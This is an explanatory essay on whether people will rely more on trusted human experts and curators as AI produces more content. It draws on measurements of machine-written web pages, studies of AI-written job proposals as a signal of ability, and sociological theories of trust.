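# Human expertise as a source of trust when machines produce most information

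## Why might AI make trusted humans more valuable?

AI systems can now write fluent text on almost any subject at almost no cost, and they also produce images, video and research findings in bulk. Some economists, critics and technology executives expect that as machines make more of what people read and see, people will rely more on particular humans, such as doctors, editors, reviewers and critics, to tell them what is reliable, what deserves their time and what it means. This prediction revives an old question in philosophy and sociology about how people who cannot check a claim themselves decide whom to believe.

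Suppose a parent is choosing a pushchair, and one model has a 4.7-star rating from 2,300 strangers. Reading every review, at twenty seconds each, would take nearly thirteen hours, and software may have written many of them. The parent has little hope of telling which. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to distinguish genuine product reviews from ones written by a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants got 50.8 per cent right, about the same as guessing. So the parent gives up on the reviews and looks for a source they trust, perhaps a magazine with a test laboratory, or a mother known for trying pushchairs on real pavements with her own children. Gautam Mukunda built an argument on this case in *The key to regaining trust in the era of AI*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of February 2026, and predicted that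 trust will "recentralize" on institutions and named people.

The parent is a novice, someone who needs an answer in a field but cannot judge its evidence directly. The laboratory's engineer is an expert, someone who knows or can do much more in the field than most people and can answer new questions in it, such as whether a wheel design released last week is safe. Deference would mean accepting the engineer's verdict in place of the parent's own assessment. An epistemic authority is a source whose word gives a person good reason to believe something without checking it.

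Interpretive authority belongs to the source people accept on what information means and why it matters, as well as whether it is true. For example, an engineer may report that a brake failed after a certain number of uses, and a reviewer interprets that finding by telling parents whether to worry. A tastemaker is a person, such as a critic, editor or curator, whose selections others follow, often in matters such as music or clothes that no laboratory could settle. Only experts and tastemakers are people by definition. A "source" could be a person, a reference book or a machine, so these definitions do not assume that people will trust humans over machines.

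### The argument in five steps

The argument starts with a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon on organisations in an "information-rich world". The blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints long passages of it. Simon argued that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, much as a growing population of rabbits consumes the available lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost therefore falls on readers, and Simon suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what the New York Times cost them.

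Simon also argued that a new department or computer eases the burden on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. A critic who listens to two hundred albums and recommends three meets this condition, and so would a program that did the same. Scarce attention creates a demand for filters, but those filters need not be people, so the argument for humans comes later, at the fourth step.

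1. Supply outruns attention. For this to be true, the material that bears on people's decisions must grow faster than the time they can give it. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Simon thought it true before the personal computer.

2. Surface signs of quality fail. Readers used to take fluent prose, specific detail or a convincing photograph as evidence that somebody had taken trouble, or had at least been there. The step holds if machines can attach those signs to a worthless item as cheaply as to a good one, and if no handy detector restores the difference. Meng and colleagues found that language models did no better than people at picking out the fake reviews.

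3. People judge the source instead of the content. They need some way of knowing who the source really is, and they have to care. Neither is guaranteed. They might believe whatever suits their existing views, or whatever they have heard most often; Mukunda cites psychological research in which repetition made claims feel true even to people who knew they were false.

4. The sources they choose are human. People must prefer a person, or an institution that people run, to the other things on offer. Those include an AI assistant and also a repaired crowd rating, which is a score formed by adding up the judgements of many ordinary users. Meng and colleagues hold that review systems are open to mechanised fraud unless they reliably verify purchases, which implies that a shop able to verify them might rescue its stars without any expert at all.

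5. Those humans deserve the trust. They must in fact know more, judge better or deal more honestly than the alternatives, and they must go on doing so once attention and money flow towards them.

Steps 1 to 4 are predictions about behaviour, while step 5 is a judgement about merit, so they need separate evidence. People could, for example, flock to a confident fraud or ignore an excellent engineer.

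Step 2 also applies to fewer texts than it first appears to, because machine authorship is not a defect in itself. A pushchair review is worthless if nobody used the pushchair, since its only use is to report experience. But a machine's summary of the crash-test figures may be good, and a reader can check it against the figures. The loss of surface signs therefore does most damage where a text reports what somebody saw, felt or tried, and where the reader has nothing to check it against.

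### Who makes the argument

Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, calls the parent's reliance on reviewers "delegated trust". In Mukunda's account, star ratings and influencers seemed for a while to be able to replace the institutions that had once held such trust, and people had reason to welcome the change because institutions grow lazy and protect themselves. Ratings and influencers are now so easy to fake that relying on them is risky. Mukunda expects people to return to recognisable institutions, named authors and visible editing, and to individuals whose past claims or choices others can check against what happened.

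In Mukunda's version of the argument, trust depends more on institutions than on individual experts. Mukunda concedes that as AI video improves, viewers will lose confidence that even a familiar Instagram reviewer exists, so somebody will have to vouch for the reviewer. Bloomberg can vouch for Mukunda because someone there has met the columnist and checked the credentials. But an essay in Tech Policy Press argues that when technical systems certify where an image came from, the certificate is worth no more than the public's trust in the institution behind it. Mukunda's remedy seems to have the same problem, since Bloomberg's assurance doesn't help a reader who thinks Bloomberg is dishonest.

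The evidence in the column is thin, though a short opinion piece has little room for more. Mukunda notes that the New York Times bought the product-testing site Wirecutter for $30 million in 2016, and that the revenue category containing it reached $70.5 million in the second quarter of 2025. That category also includes licensing and other income, so it is a poor measure of trust. Mukunda's other example, Wikipedia, doesn't fit the thesis well, because its volunteer editors are much more like the scattered strangers people are supposedly abandoning than like a newspaper's staff. Unlike people who leave star ratings, however, these editors enforce rules about sources.

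In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) argues that volunteer moderators are one reason why Reddit and Wikipedia contain far less machine-made text than LinkedIn. Sarah Gilbert studies online communities and helps to moderate AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer the public's questions about history. These trusted humans need not be famous or employed by anybody. But the work is exhausting, and Gilbert's "for now" is a warning that the supply of people willing to do it may run out.

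Kyle Chayka, a staff writer at The New Yorker, is concerned more with what is worth attention than with what is true. In the May 2024 essay *The New Generation of Online Culture Curators*, which the blog beSpacific excerpted, Chayka described an internet where recommendation algorithms lead nowhere in particular and machine-made pages clog the search results. Chayka argued that people in that position need "personable human guides" with a cultivated taste in music, fashion, books or food. These tastemakers hold no credentials, and they have to earn a living. One makes sponsored TikTok videos, mainly for makers of audio equipment; another, who writes a fashion newsletter, takes a commission when a reader clicks through and buys. A reader could therefore follow a human guide for excellent reasons and still get advice biased by money, although neither arrangement shows that the recommendations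 are bad. This is a problem for step 5 that has nothing to do with AI.

By 2026 people inside the AI industry were making a similar case, and Chayka had become one of its critics. Nguyen's *Why We Like Things* quotes Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as saying that when anyone can make anything, what people choose to make sets them apart. Graham is talking about the taste of makers and Chayka about guides for an audience, but both treat selection as the part that stays human. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that this is a mistake, because language models already contain judgements of taste, drawn from the criticism in their training text and the scores that people give their answers. Chayka objects to the motive behind the industry's talk of taste, which *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"* calls "taste-washing", a humanist gloss on tools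 that many people find threatening. Chayka urges readers to think about their own taste and keep it apart from the machinery, which is rather different advice from finding a good guide.

In a post of 31 December 2025, which The Keyword summarised, Instagram head Adam Mosseri argued that trust will depend increasingly on who shares a picture and less on how the picture looks. This is step 3 almost word for word, but Mosseri did not claim that the person sharing would be an expert. According to Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he proposed that camera makers could sign images cryptographically when they are taken. Engadget observed that this would leave Instagram's problem for others to solve.

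### Three reasons for wanting a human

These versions rest on three different reasons for wanting a person involved: the person may be more accurate, the person may be someone to hold responsible, or people may simply prefer human involvement. Writers often treat these reasons as one, but a more accurate AI would remove only the first.

Accuracy is the first reason most people would give for valuing a trusted human. A mother who has tried a pushchair on a kerb knows more about how it handles than someone who writes a fake review without having used it. But in any field where a machine gives better answers, accuracy becomes a reason to consult the machine.

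Humans can also be held responsible for their work. Mukunda jokes that the person at Bloomberg who checked the columnist's credentials would be fired if the columnist turned out to be a chatbot. The underlying argument is that someone who could lose their job has a reason to be careful, and the reader has somewhere to take a complaint. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas made the same point about lawyers. Clients pay partly for somebody to stand behind the work, and licensing rules keep humans in the job for reasons unrelated to how well they do it.

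In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) combine responsibility and accuracy in an economic model. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because verification takes human time and experience. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and income moves to those who can check the output or will insure it. Catalini and colleagues warn against closing the gap by having AI check AI, since the two may share the same blind spots.

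Their model gives human experts a strong position, except that bearing a loss and understanding a result are separate services. A company with enough capital could guarantee its AI's answers and pay out when they were wrong, and a customer who wanted only compensation would then not need an expert. The company itself would still need an expert if it could not price the risk sensibly without one.

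The remaining reason is that people simply prefer human involvement. *What will be scarce?*, by Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, bases a forecast about the whole economy on this preference. It defines a "relational sector" of goods and services in which the human element is part of the value, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods. Imas predicts that automation will make ordinary products cheap, leaving people with more real income. Richer people do not buy proportionally more of everything. Farming, for example, employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 per cent today, because there is a limit to what anyone can eat. Spending would instead move to goods with a high income elasticity, for which demand grows faster than income. If a household's income doubles while its spending on such goods triples, their share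 of its budget rises from, for example, 10 per cent to 15.

Imas expects relational goods to behave this way because part of their appeal is status and exclusivity, which are comparative, so people do not easily get enough of them. Imas's evidence for the general pattern is a 2021 study by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attributed over 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes. For the premium on human work, Imas draws on experiments in which people bid for art prints.

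Imas's argument does not require people to be as good at a task as machines. In the interview with Patel, Imas proposed identifying relational jobs by offering customers a service performed entirely by machines and the same service with one task left to a person, then seeing whether they will pay more for the second. Imas's example is a doctor who only delivers the diagnosis and supports the patient, while machines do everything else. Even if the machine diagnoses better than any doctor, the patient may still want to hear the news from a person and be willing to pay for it.

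It survives, however, only in a much weaker form. The patient in this example pays the doctor but defers to the software on the medical question, so the doctor keeps an income without keeping epistemic authority. The doctor might retain some interpretive authority if the patient relies on the conversation to understand what the diagnosis will mean for the years ahead, but that is an extra claim and is not part of Imas's economics. A growing relational sector would show that people value other people, but not that they trust them as judges, still less that they ought to.

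Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, doubts that the sector will grow even in Imas's sense. In a comment on the essay, Trammell notes that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero because new technology kept giving people other things to buy. Imas replies that the claim is only that the sector will remain substantial, not that wages will take a larger share of the economy, and admits in the interview that nobody has data on what people will pay to keep a human involved. Trammell's objection seems strong on the size of the sector. It is weaker against the prediction about trust, since a patient can insist on a human doctor while spending most of the household budget on machines. Trammell also told Patel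 that licensing rules and the habit of trusting only humans as judges or jurors are transitional. That is more troubling for the prediction about trust, because if it is true, part of the argument from responsibility will hold only for a time.

The main rival prediction is that people, whose attention is scarce, will turn to an AI rather than a human to interpret information for them. In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, Fang describes AI systems that already take in published work, interpret it and turn it into an answer, so that the reader never needs to open the original.

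## What does cheap machine writing do to signs of quality?

Researchers now have fairly good measurements relevant to step 1 of the argument, that supply exceeds attention, and step 2, that surface signs of quality fail. But counts of machine-made material are easy to misread.

### How much is machine-made?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24 per cent of pages on the public web in August 2026 contained text that a language model wrote or edited. They worked from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected between 2019 and 2026. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

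Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that 20.9 per cent of the sites sampled from Common Crawl for the first seven months of 2026 consisted mostly of machine-written prose with little human input, up from 2 per cent in late 2022. The firm Graphite counts newly published English-language articles rather than whole sites. According to Visokay and colleagues, it found that the machine-written share rose steeply at first, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. These results can all be true. If machines write a steady half of new articles, for example, their share of everything online will keep rising for years, because people wrote most of the older pages.

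The AI-generated share of new material is even higher in music. The streaming service Deezer reported in April 2026, in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, that it was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By July it had announced, in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, that these tracks had peaked in June at more than half of all new uploads.

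Nobody observed how these items were made, so the figures depend on detectors, programs that estimate from the finished item whether a machine produced it. Text detectors have two common designs. A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as human or machine. A predictability detector, such as the widely used Binoculars, measures how easily a language model could have predicted each word, since models tend to choose likely words. Both make mistakes, but on different texts. A predictability detector also flags any human text that language models have memorised, which is why He and Govindan's system classified a site hosting the Bible as machine-written.

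Even a low false-alarm rate matters when people wrote most of the material. Suppose that 50 sites in 1,000 are machine-written, and that a detector catches all 50 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 950. It will flag about 60 sites, roughly one in six of them wrongly. He and Govindan reduce the problem by scoring fifteen pages from each site and combining the scores, which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.12 per cent on sites of known origin. Their detector misses text from the newest models, so they treat their counts as lower bounds.

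Visokay and colleagues accept that the detectors will err and correct the total instead. Almost no web page from before 2022 came from a language model, so the pages that a detector flags in that period reveal its false-alarm rate. Labelled test documents reveal its hit rate, the fraction of machine text that it catches. In its simplest form, the correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

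If a detector flags 25 per cent of pages, with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent and a hit rate of 85 per cent, the true share of machine-written pages would be about 27 per cent. But both rates vary. The classifier that Visokay and colleagues used raises fewer false alarms than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on .com sites, and Binoculars caught only about 15 per cent of the machine text in their test of languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated the rates separately for different languages, lengths and kinds of site. A study that reports only how many pages one detector flagged leaves that detector's errors uncorrected.

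The correction works for estimates across many texts, but it can't show whether AI wrote a particular one. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after awarding the prize, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-written. The author denies using AI.

Unaided people are also bad at detecting machine-made work, and not only product reviews. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites a field experiment at a British university in which examiners missed 94 per cent of the AI-written exam answers, and a blind test in eight countries in which 97 per cent of listeners could not tell AI music from human music. The AI-written exam answers also scored half a grade boundary above those of real students, so machine writing can be good and still be worthless as evidence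 of what a student knows.

### What people read, hear and buy

Much of this material reaches hardly anyone. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6 per cent of pages contained machine text, compared with 27.5 per cent in the least central group. Nearly four-fifths of the growth in machine text since 2021 came from the two least central groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The most central group has only about 900 sites, but somebody who followed links at random would spend about 30 per cent of their time there.

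Real readers mostly find pages through search engines, where they have less protection. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to queries through Bing in 2025, and about two-thirds returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top twenty results.

AI tracks made up 44 per cent of uploads to Deezer in April 2026 but only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer classed 85 per cent of those streams as fraudulent, so genuine plays of AI tracks were well under 1 per cent of all streams. These figures are weak evidence of what listeners want, because Deezer tags AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. They also do not show that listeners knowingly avoid AI music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of streaming users surveyed thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data indicated that 57 per cent of people do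 have some. The two figures may not describe the same people, because one comes from a survey and the other from company records.

CGTrader is an online marketplace where architects and game designers buy 3D models. According to its report *3D Model Market Trends 2026*, AI-generated models made up 17.6 per cent of uploads from June 2025 to May 2026, but 2.6 per cent of purchases and 1.1 per cent of revenue. Rogelberg's Fortune article *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* (2026) presented these figures as a case of consumers "snubbing" AI products.

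The comparison between uploads and purchases is weaker evidence against AI models than it seems. Uploads include only new models, whereas buyers choose from a catalogue of more than two million, and CGTrader had begun accepting AI models only about a year earlier. The company says that its listings grew by 18.5 per cent. If this describes the whole catalogue, AI models would have made up a little under 3 per cent of it by the end of the year, close to their share of purchases. That share had also more than tripled during the year, from about 1 to 3.5 per cent. Buyers may have been choosing AI models about as often as one would expect from their share of the catalogue and paying much less for them, since the average AI purchase brought in about 40 per cent as much as the average purchase overall.

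Still, 20 per cent of buyers in CGTrader's survey had tried AI-generated models and found them not good enough, while 5 per cent said they worked well. CGTrader has an interest in this result because it sells the work of human designers, but its explanation is plausible. Buyers can examine previews and technical specifications before they pay, and a file for a 3D printer either prints or fails, so step 2 barely applies here.

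Step 1 is true of what people publish but only partly true of what readers encounter. Search engines, playlists and shop rankings absorb much of the excess, as Herbert Simon said a filter should. The burden falls most heavily on people who have to read whatever arrives, such as editors, examiners and employers. In 2023, the fiction magazine Clarkesworld had to stop taking submissions for a time because it received so many machine-written stories. These readers also rely most on quick signs of quality.

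### Why a cheap letter tells the reader less

The standard account of signs of quality comes from the economist Michael Spence, whose 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* examined how employers can learn anything from qualifications that candidates choose for themselves. A signal is an observable sign of hidden quality. Spence argued that a signal can be informative even if it has no use in the job, provided that it is easier for able candidates to obtain than for others. It separates the two groups when the reward is worth the effort for able candidates but not for less able ones.

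Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 30 of them are able. A well-tailored letter is worth 3 units of effort to its writer. Writing one takes an able applicant 1 unit, because someone who understands the job can quickly see what to write, but it takes a less able applicant 4 units of research and redrafting. Able applicants therefore gain 2 units by writing one, while less able applicants would lose 1 and don't bother. The employer receives 30 good letters, all from able people, so a good letter raises the chance that its writer is able from 30 per cent to 100.

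Now suppose a language model cuts the cost of a good letter to 0.2 for everyone. Each applicant would gain 2.8 by sending one, so all 100 do. Only 30 of those letters come from able people, so after reading a good letter the employer still puts the chance that its sender is able at 30 per cent, and the letters no longer help in choosing between applicants. The decline can be gradual. If only half of the less able applicants had the tool, the employer would see 65 good letters, 46 per cent of them from able applicants.

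The reward would also fall below 3. If 3 was the extra value of an able worker, an employer who now has a 30 per cent chance of getting one would pay at most 0.9 for that chance. But 0.9 still exceeds 0.2, and an applicant who sends no letter may look lazy, so people keep writing letters even though employers learn nothing from them.

The letter stops working as a sign of ability when a new tool closes the gap in effort between able people and the rest. If the effort had fallen to 0.2 for the able and only to 3.5 for the rest, the letter would have worked as well as before and taken everyone less time. Whether a tool closes the gap has to be measured.

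### Job applications and pitches

The best measurements come from Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and freelancers bid with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs there. It used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the freelancer had spent on the proposal.

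Before language models spread, the proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more than average improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers who put in more effort wrote better-tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job. After the models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and among the workers they hired, tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the task. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to involve less effort.

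Galdin and Silbert then asked what would happen if written proposals carried no information. They built a model of the market from data that predate language models and simulated hiring without the proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Nobody has observed shifts of this size on the site. The figures also assume that employers judge workers only by the bid and the visible profile, but in practice employers can talk to a bidder before deciding.

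In the simulated market, losing the signal reduced total gains to workers and employers by only 1 per cent. Employers came out very slightly ahead, because workers competed on price and wages fell by 5 per cent. Most of the harm went to able workers, who tend to charge more and could no longer show employers that they were more able.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site's launch of an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. Only some membership plans included the tool, so they could compare workers with and without access, using 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs. Using the tool raised the overlap between a letter and the job post by 1.36 standard deviations. It also seems to have raised the chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by about 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. That estimate is imprecise, and the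 benefit faded after two months. Tailoring improved most for workers who had written the weakest letters, so the tool narrowed the gap between strong and weak letters that the signal depended on.

Across the market, the correlation between a letter's fit and a callback fell by 51 per cent, and the correlation with a job offer fell by 79 per cent. Workers had used the tool for only 17 per cent of letters, though some may have been using other chatbots, since GPT-4 had come out a month earlier. Employers could not tell which letters came from a machine. Once readers start to doubt every letter, letters can become a less useful signal for all applicants, even if only a minority use a chatbot.

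Workers' edits to the drafts still carried some information. Most workers sent the drafts almost unchanged. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, the chance of an offer rose by about half of the usual rate, even though the employer could not see that effort directly.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors read the pitches and guessed each writer's experience, and the researchers checked the guesses against the writer's real experience. Access to ChatGPT made the pitches better and more alike, but it increased the readers' errors by only 4 to 9 per cent.

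Their theory explains why the loss could be larger or smaller, or even become a gain. They treat the quality of a pitch as the sum of effort, expertise, luck and a boost from AI. If the boost is similar for everyone, or greater for non-experts, pitches become harder to tell apart. If experts get a much larger boost, their pitches stand out more and readers judge better than before. This happened among writers from non-English-speaking countries. A natural explanation is that imperfect English had been hiding the experts' knowledge, and ChatGPT fixed the English but didn't supply expertise to those who lacked it.

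### Complex prose in science

Scientists have long treated writing as a rough guide to the care behind a paper. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested this guide in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Science, 2025), using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector on abstracts from before 2023 and versions of them rewritten by GPT-3.5. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a sign of quality.

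More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference, so slow journals alone do not explain it.

If complex prose had only stopped being a sign of quality, it would have no relation to publication, so the reversal needs another explanation. Authors with thin results may rely most on AI to polish their writing, which would make ornate AI prose a warning sign. But reviewers decide what gets published, and some of them may mark down a paper because it sounds like a chatbot, whatever its merits. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show that using AI made any paper worse, since scientists chose for themselves whether to use it. The practical result for an editor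 is much the same either way, because complex prose is now a good sign or a bad one depending on whether the author used AI, which the editor usually doesn't know.

Scientists who took up language models then posted between 36 and 60 per cent more papers than similar colleagues who had not, depending on the archive. The increase was largest, at up to 89 per cent, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who had probably found writing in English hardest. Kusumegi and colleagues rightly count this as a gain. Some of the weak signals of quality that AI has destroyed measured fluency and excluded people who lacked it.

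### What takes the place of the lost signs?

People may try to restore the old signal by producing more of it. Cetemen and Ozdenoren model workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own to employers who cannot tell it from the workers' own. Unlike the single letter in the example above, a submission in this model can always be made larger. Weaker workers buy some or all of what they submit, so stronger workers must submit more to stay ahead. Employers can still work out who is able, but unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers work harder than before. In a setting like education, where the submitted work has no other use, no worker gains unless AI is very cheap.

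In the model, as the price of AI approaches zero, the number of submissions grows without limit, effort falls to zero, and able workers spend so much on standing out that they end up no better off than the least able. If workers can also sell their output elsewhere, cheap AI leads all of them to put too little into building skill, because what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work. The model is simplified and assumes that employers always draw correct conclusions, but it identifies a harm that the hiring studies miss. Early work trains people as well as showing employers what they can do, so people who pay for AI to produce that work may miss the training.

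The more promising replacement is a test that is still harder for people without the expertise, such as a supervised exam, where candidates have to know the subject themselves. The accountancy body ACCA moved its regular exams into test centres from March 2026, wherever a centre was available, because it no longer trusted remote exams.

Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions, offers a similar test, but not in person. Entrants make predictions, and the site scores them against answers it has withheld. Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, examined 444,698 entries to see whether medals won this way still predict a person's later results. They mostly do. The site's lifetime ranks, which it awards for accumulated medals, explained 5.9 per cent of the variation in results within a competition before ChatGPT and 4.7 per cent from 2023 to 2025. This decline of a fifth is far smaller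 than the one for cover letters, but both figures are low, so even a genuine credential leaves most of a person's next result unexplained.

Kaggle does not ban AI assistance, so a medal shows what a person and their tools can do together. That may be what an employer wants to know, but it is not enough for someone who needs an expert who can catch the tools' mistakes.

More surprisingly, Yao found that even before ChatGPT arrived, medals older than a year added very little to predictions, while one medal from the past year predicted a finish 10 to 12 percentile points higher. The pattern was the same afterwards, so the reasons an old medal is a poor guide today have little to do with AI. Skills fade, people stop trying, or the tasks change. Kaggle's ranks don't reflect this, because every medal counts equally for life. In about a quarter of recent entries by people with a rank, every medal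 behind the rank was more than a year old. Yao built an index that gives recent medals more weight, and it predicted results about 13 per cent better than the ranks did, although the ranks were still better at picking out the very best performers. Data science changes unusually fast, and a surgeon's or historian's credentials may well last longer. But a qualification from before 2022 isn't necessarily sound just because no machine could have earned it.

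There is direct evidence of some shift towards judging the source instead of the content, as step 3 predicts. On Freelancer.com, the correlation between callbacks and a worker's past reviews rose by 5 per cent as the letters lost their value. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, readers who knew that writers could use ChatGPT wanted 6 to 9 per cent more of the costlier kinds of evidence, such as background checks and market research. These changes are small beside the 51 per cent fall in the value of a letter's fit. Market research also examines the business idea rather than the person proposing it, so greater demand for it doesn't support step 3.

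The Freelancer.com result is also ambiguous because the site uses past reviews to order the bids that employers see. An employer who has given up on reading letters and hires from the top of the page will therefore appear to be relying on reputation. The review score is also a crowd rating, which Mukunda expects people to abandon, but unlike a pushchair's star rating, it can only come from people who took part in a job through the site. Employers who lost one signal seem to have turned to a rating that was harder to fake, without needing an expert or an editor to vouch for anyone.

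In science, the equivalent would be to favour famous authors and universities. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may do this as prose becomes uninformative, which would undo much of the benefit to researchers outside the established centres. They did not measure whether it was happening, and their data end in June 2024, so this is a forecast, whereas the move to past reviews has been observed. Pedigree would also be a worse substitute than past reviews, because a review at least concerns the person's own work, while a university's name mostly reflects other people's work.

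Capable newcomers stand to lose most from any of these changes. Someone bidding for a first job on Freelancer.com could once compete with an established rival by reading the job post carefully and writing a reply that showed it. That reply now looks like everyone else's, and the newcomer has no reviews. Employers may lose too, because a worker's visible profile was never much of a guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that differences in profile, including reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. Cui and colleagues raise the same concern about newcomers, though they found no change in the overall rate of hiring. A scored test such as Kaggle's gives unknown people a better chance, since anyone can enter and last year's winners have to keep winning. But someone has to pay to set the problem and keep the answers secret, which is hard to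 justify for a $30 job.

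## How do people come to trust experts they cannot check?

An employer on Freelancer.com can at least see whether the finished code runs. Someone who takes a daily blood-pressure tablet may never learn whether it prevented a stroke, and few patients could assess the drug trials themselves, but most take the tablet anyway. So people were judging the source instead of the content, as expected from step 3 of the argument, long before chatbots existed. Sociologists have several explanations of how people do this, and not all of them involve trusting an expert.

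### Acting without checking

A person stepping into a lift could wonder about the cable, the last inspection and whether the inspector took a bribe. Anyone who worked through every such possibility would never take the lift. In *Trust and Power* (2017), an English edition of two German books from 1968 and 1975, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argues that the future always holds more possibilities than people can prepare for, and that trust lets them act by disregarding most of these. A passenger who trusts the lift has learned nothing new about the cable, but no longer plans for its failure.

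Distrust, like trust, simplifies decisions. A driver who believes no mechanic can simply decline when one recommends new brakes. But Luhmann thought distrust was more demanding than trust, because distrustful people want more information while accepting less of it, and so come to depend heavily on the few sources they still accept. This is close to the prediction that a flood of machine-made text will send people back to a small number of trusted humans. Relying on fewer people doesn't ensure that they are good sources, however, and the driver may end up depending on an excellent mechanic or on an opinionated relative.

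Luhmann's 1988 essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* distinguishes trust from confidence. People have confidence when they do not consider an alternative, as when they drink from the tap. They trust when they choose a risk they could have avoided, as when they buy a used car. Convincing fakes could turn confidence into trust. Someone who used to believe photographs on sight now has to decide whose photographs to believe, and can regret the decision.

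In *The Consequences of Modernity*, the sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990) asked why people rely on whole systems of knowledge, such as medicine and aviation, that they do not understand. One reason he gave is schooling. Children first meet science as a set of settled results, and only those who study it for years learn how much scientists dispute, so most people leave school with a general respect for technical knowledge. Another reason is that people have little choice. Someone who dislikes fluoride can buy bottled water but can hardly refuse piped water altogether.

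People also meet these systems at what Giddens calls access points, where a particular person represents the system. An airline passenger cannot inspect the engines or assess the pilot's training, but can see that the cabin crew look calm during turbulence. Giddens thought this deliberate calm probably reassures passengers as much as any number of safety statistics. A bad encounter has the opposite effect. An investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice may give up shares for good, even if the broker was unusually incompetent.

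This explains how people trust experts they cannot check, but it also means they may trust the wrong ones, because a calm manner is easier to learn than medicine. Giddens adds that professionals keep much of their work out of sight, and that patients would trust hospitals less if they knew about all the mistakes on the wards.

In a poll of UK adults by the Academy of Medical Sciences, *Can you spot health misinformation?*, 49 per cent trusted their GP most for health information, as Giddens would expect, but 37 per cent trusted the NHS website most. Many people apparently do not need to meet an expert to trust health information, at least when they already know the institution that runs the website.

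### The people in between

Much expert knowledge reaches people through somebody who is not an expert. For *Personal Influence* (1955), the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld had their team interview about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about recent decisions on groceries, fashion, films and public affairs. They proposed a "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, who follow a subject closely, and from them to their friends and relatives. Opinion leaders were rarely prominent, and few led on every subject. Women took advice about household goods from wives with large families, and about films from the young and single.

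The friend everyone consults before buying a phone plays the same part today. The friend has read more reviews than anyone else in the group, knows what each person can afford and has nothing to sell, but need not know how to design a phone. Later research weakened the claim that people get the news itself from acquaintances. Paul Deutschmann and Wayne Danielson found in 1960 that most people heard about major events directly from the media. Acquaintances seem to matter more for how people interpret the news, though their authority there is modest.

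Research on attitudes to science suggests that trust in experts depends on more than their competence. *Public Attitudes to R&D 2025* (2026), by CaSE, a British group that campaigns for science, describes participants who wanted to hear from researchers because they are "experts", and others who preferred people in their own community or "more like them". In *Britain talks trust in science*, Herrick, Tryl and Henderson (2026) found that people were more likely to trust scientists for accurate information if they thought scientists shared their values and spoke to others with respect.

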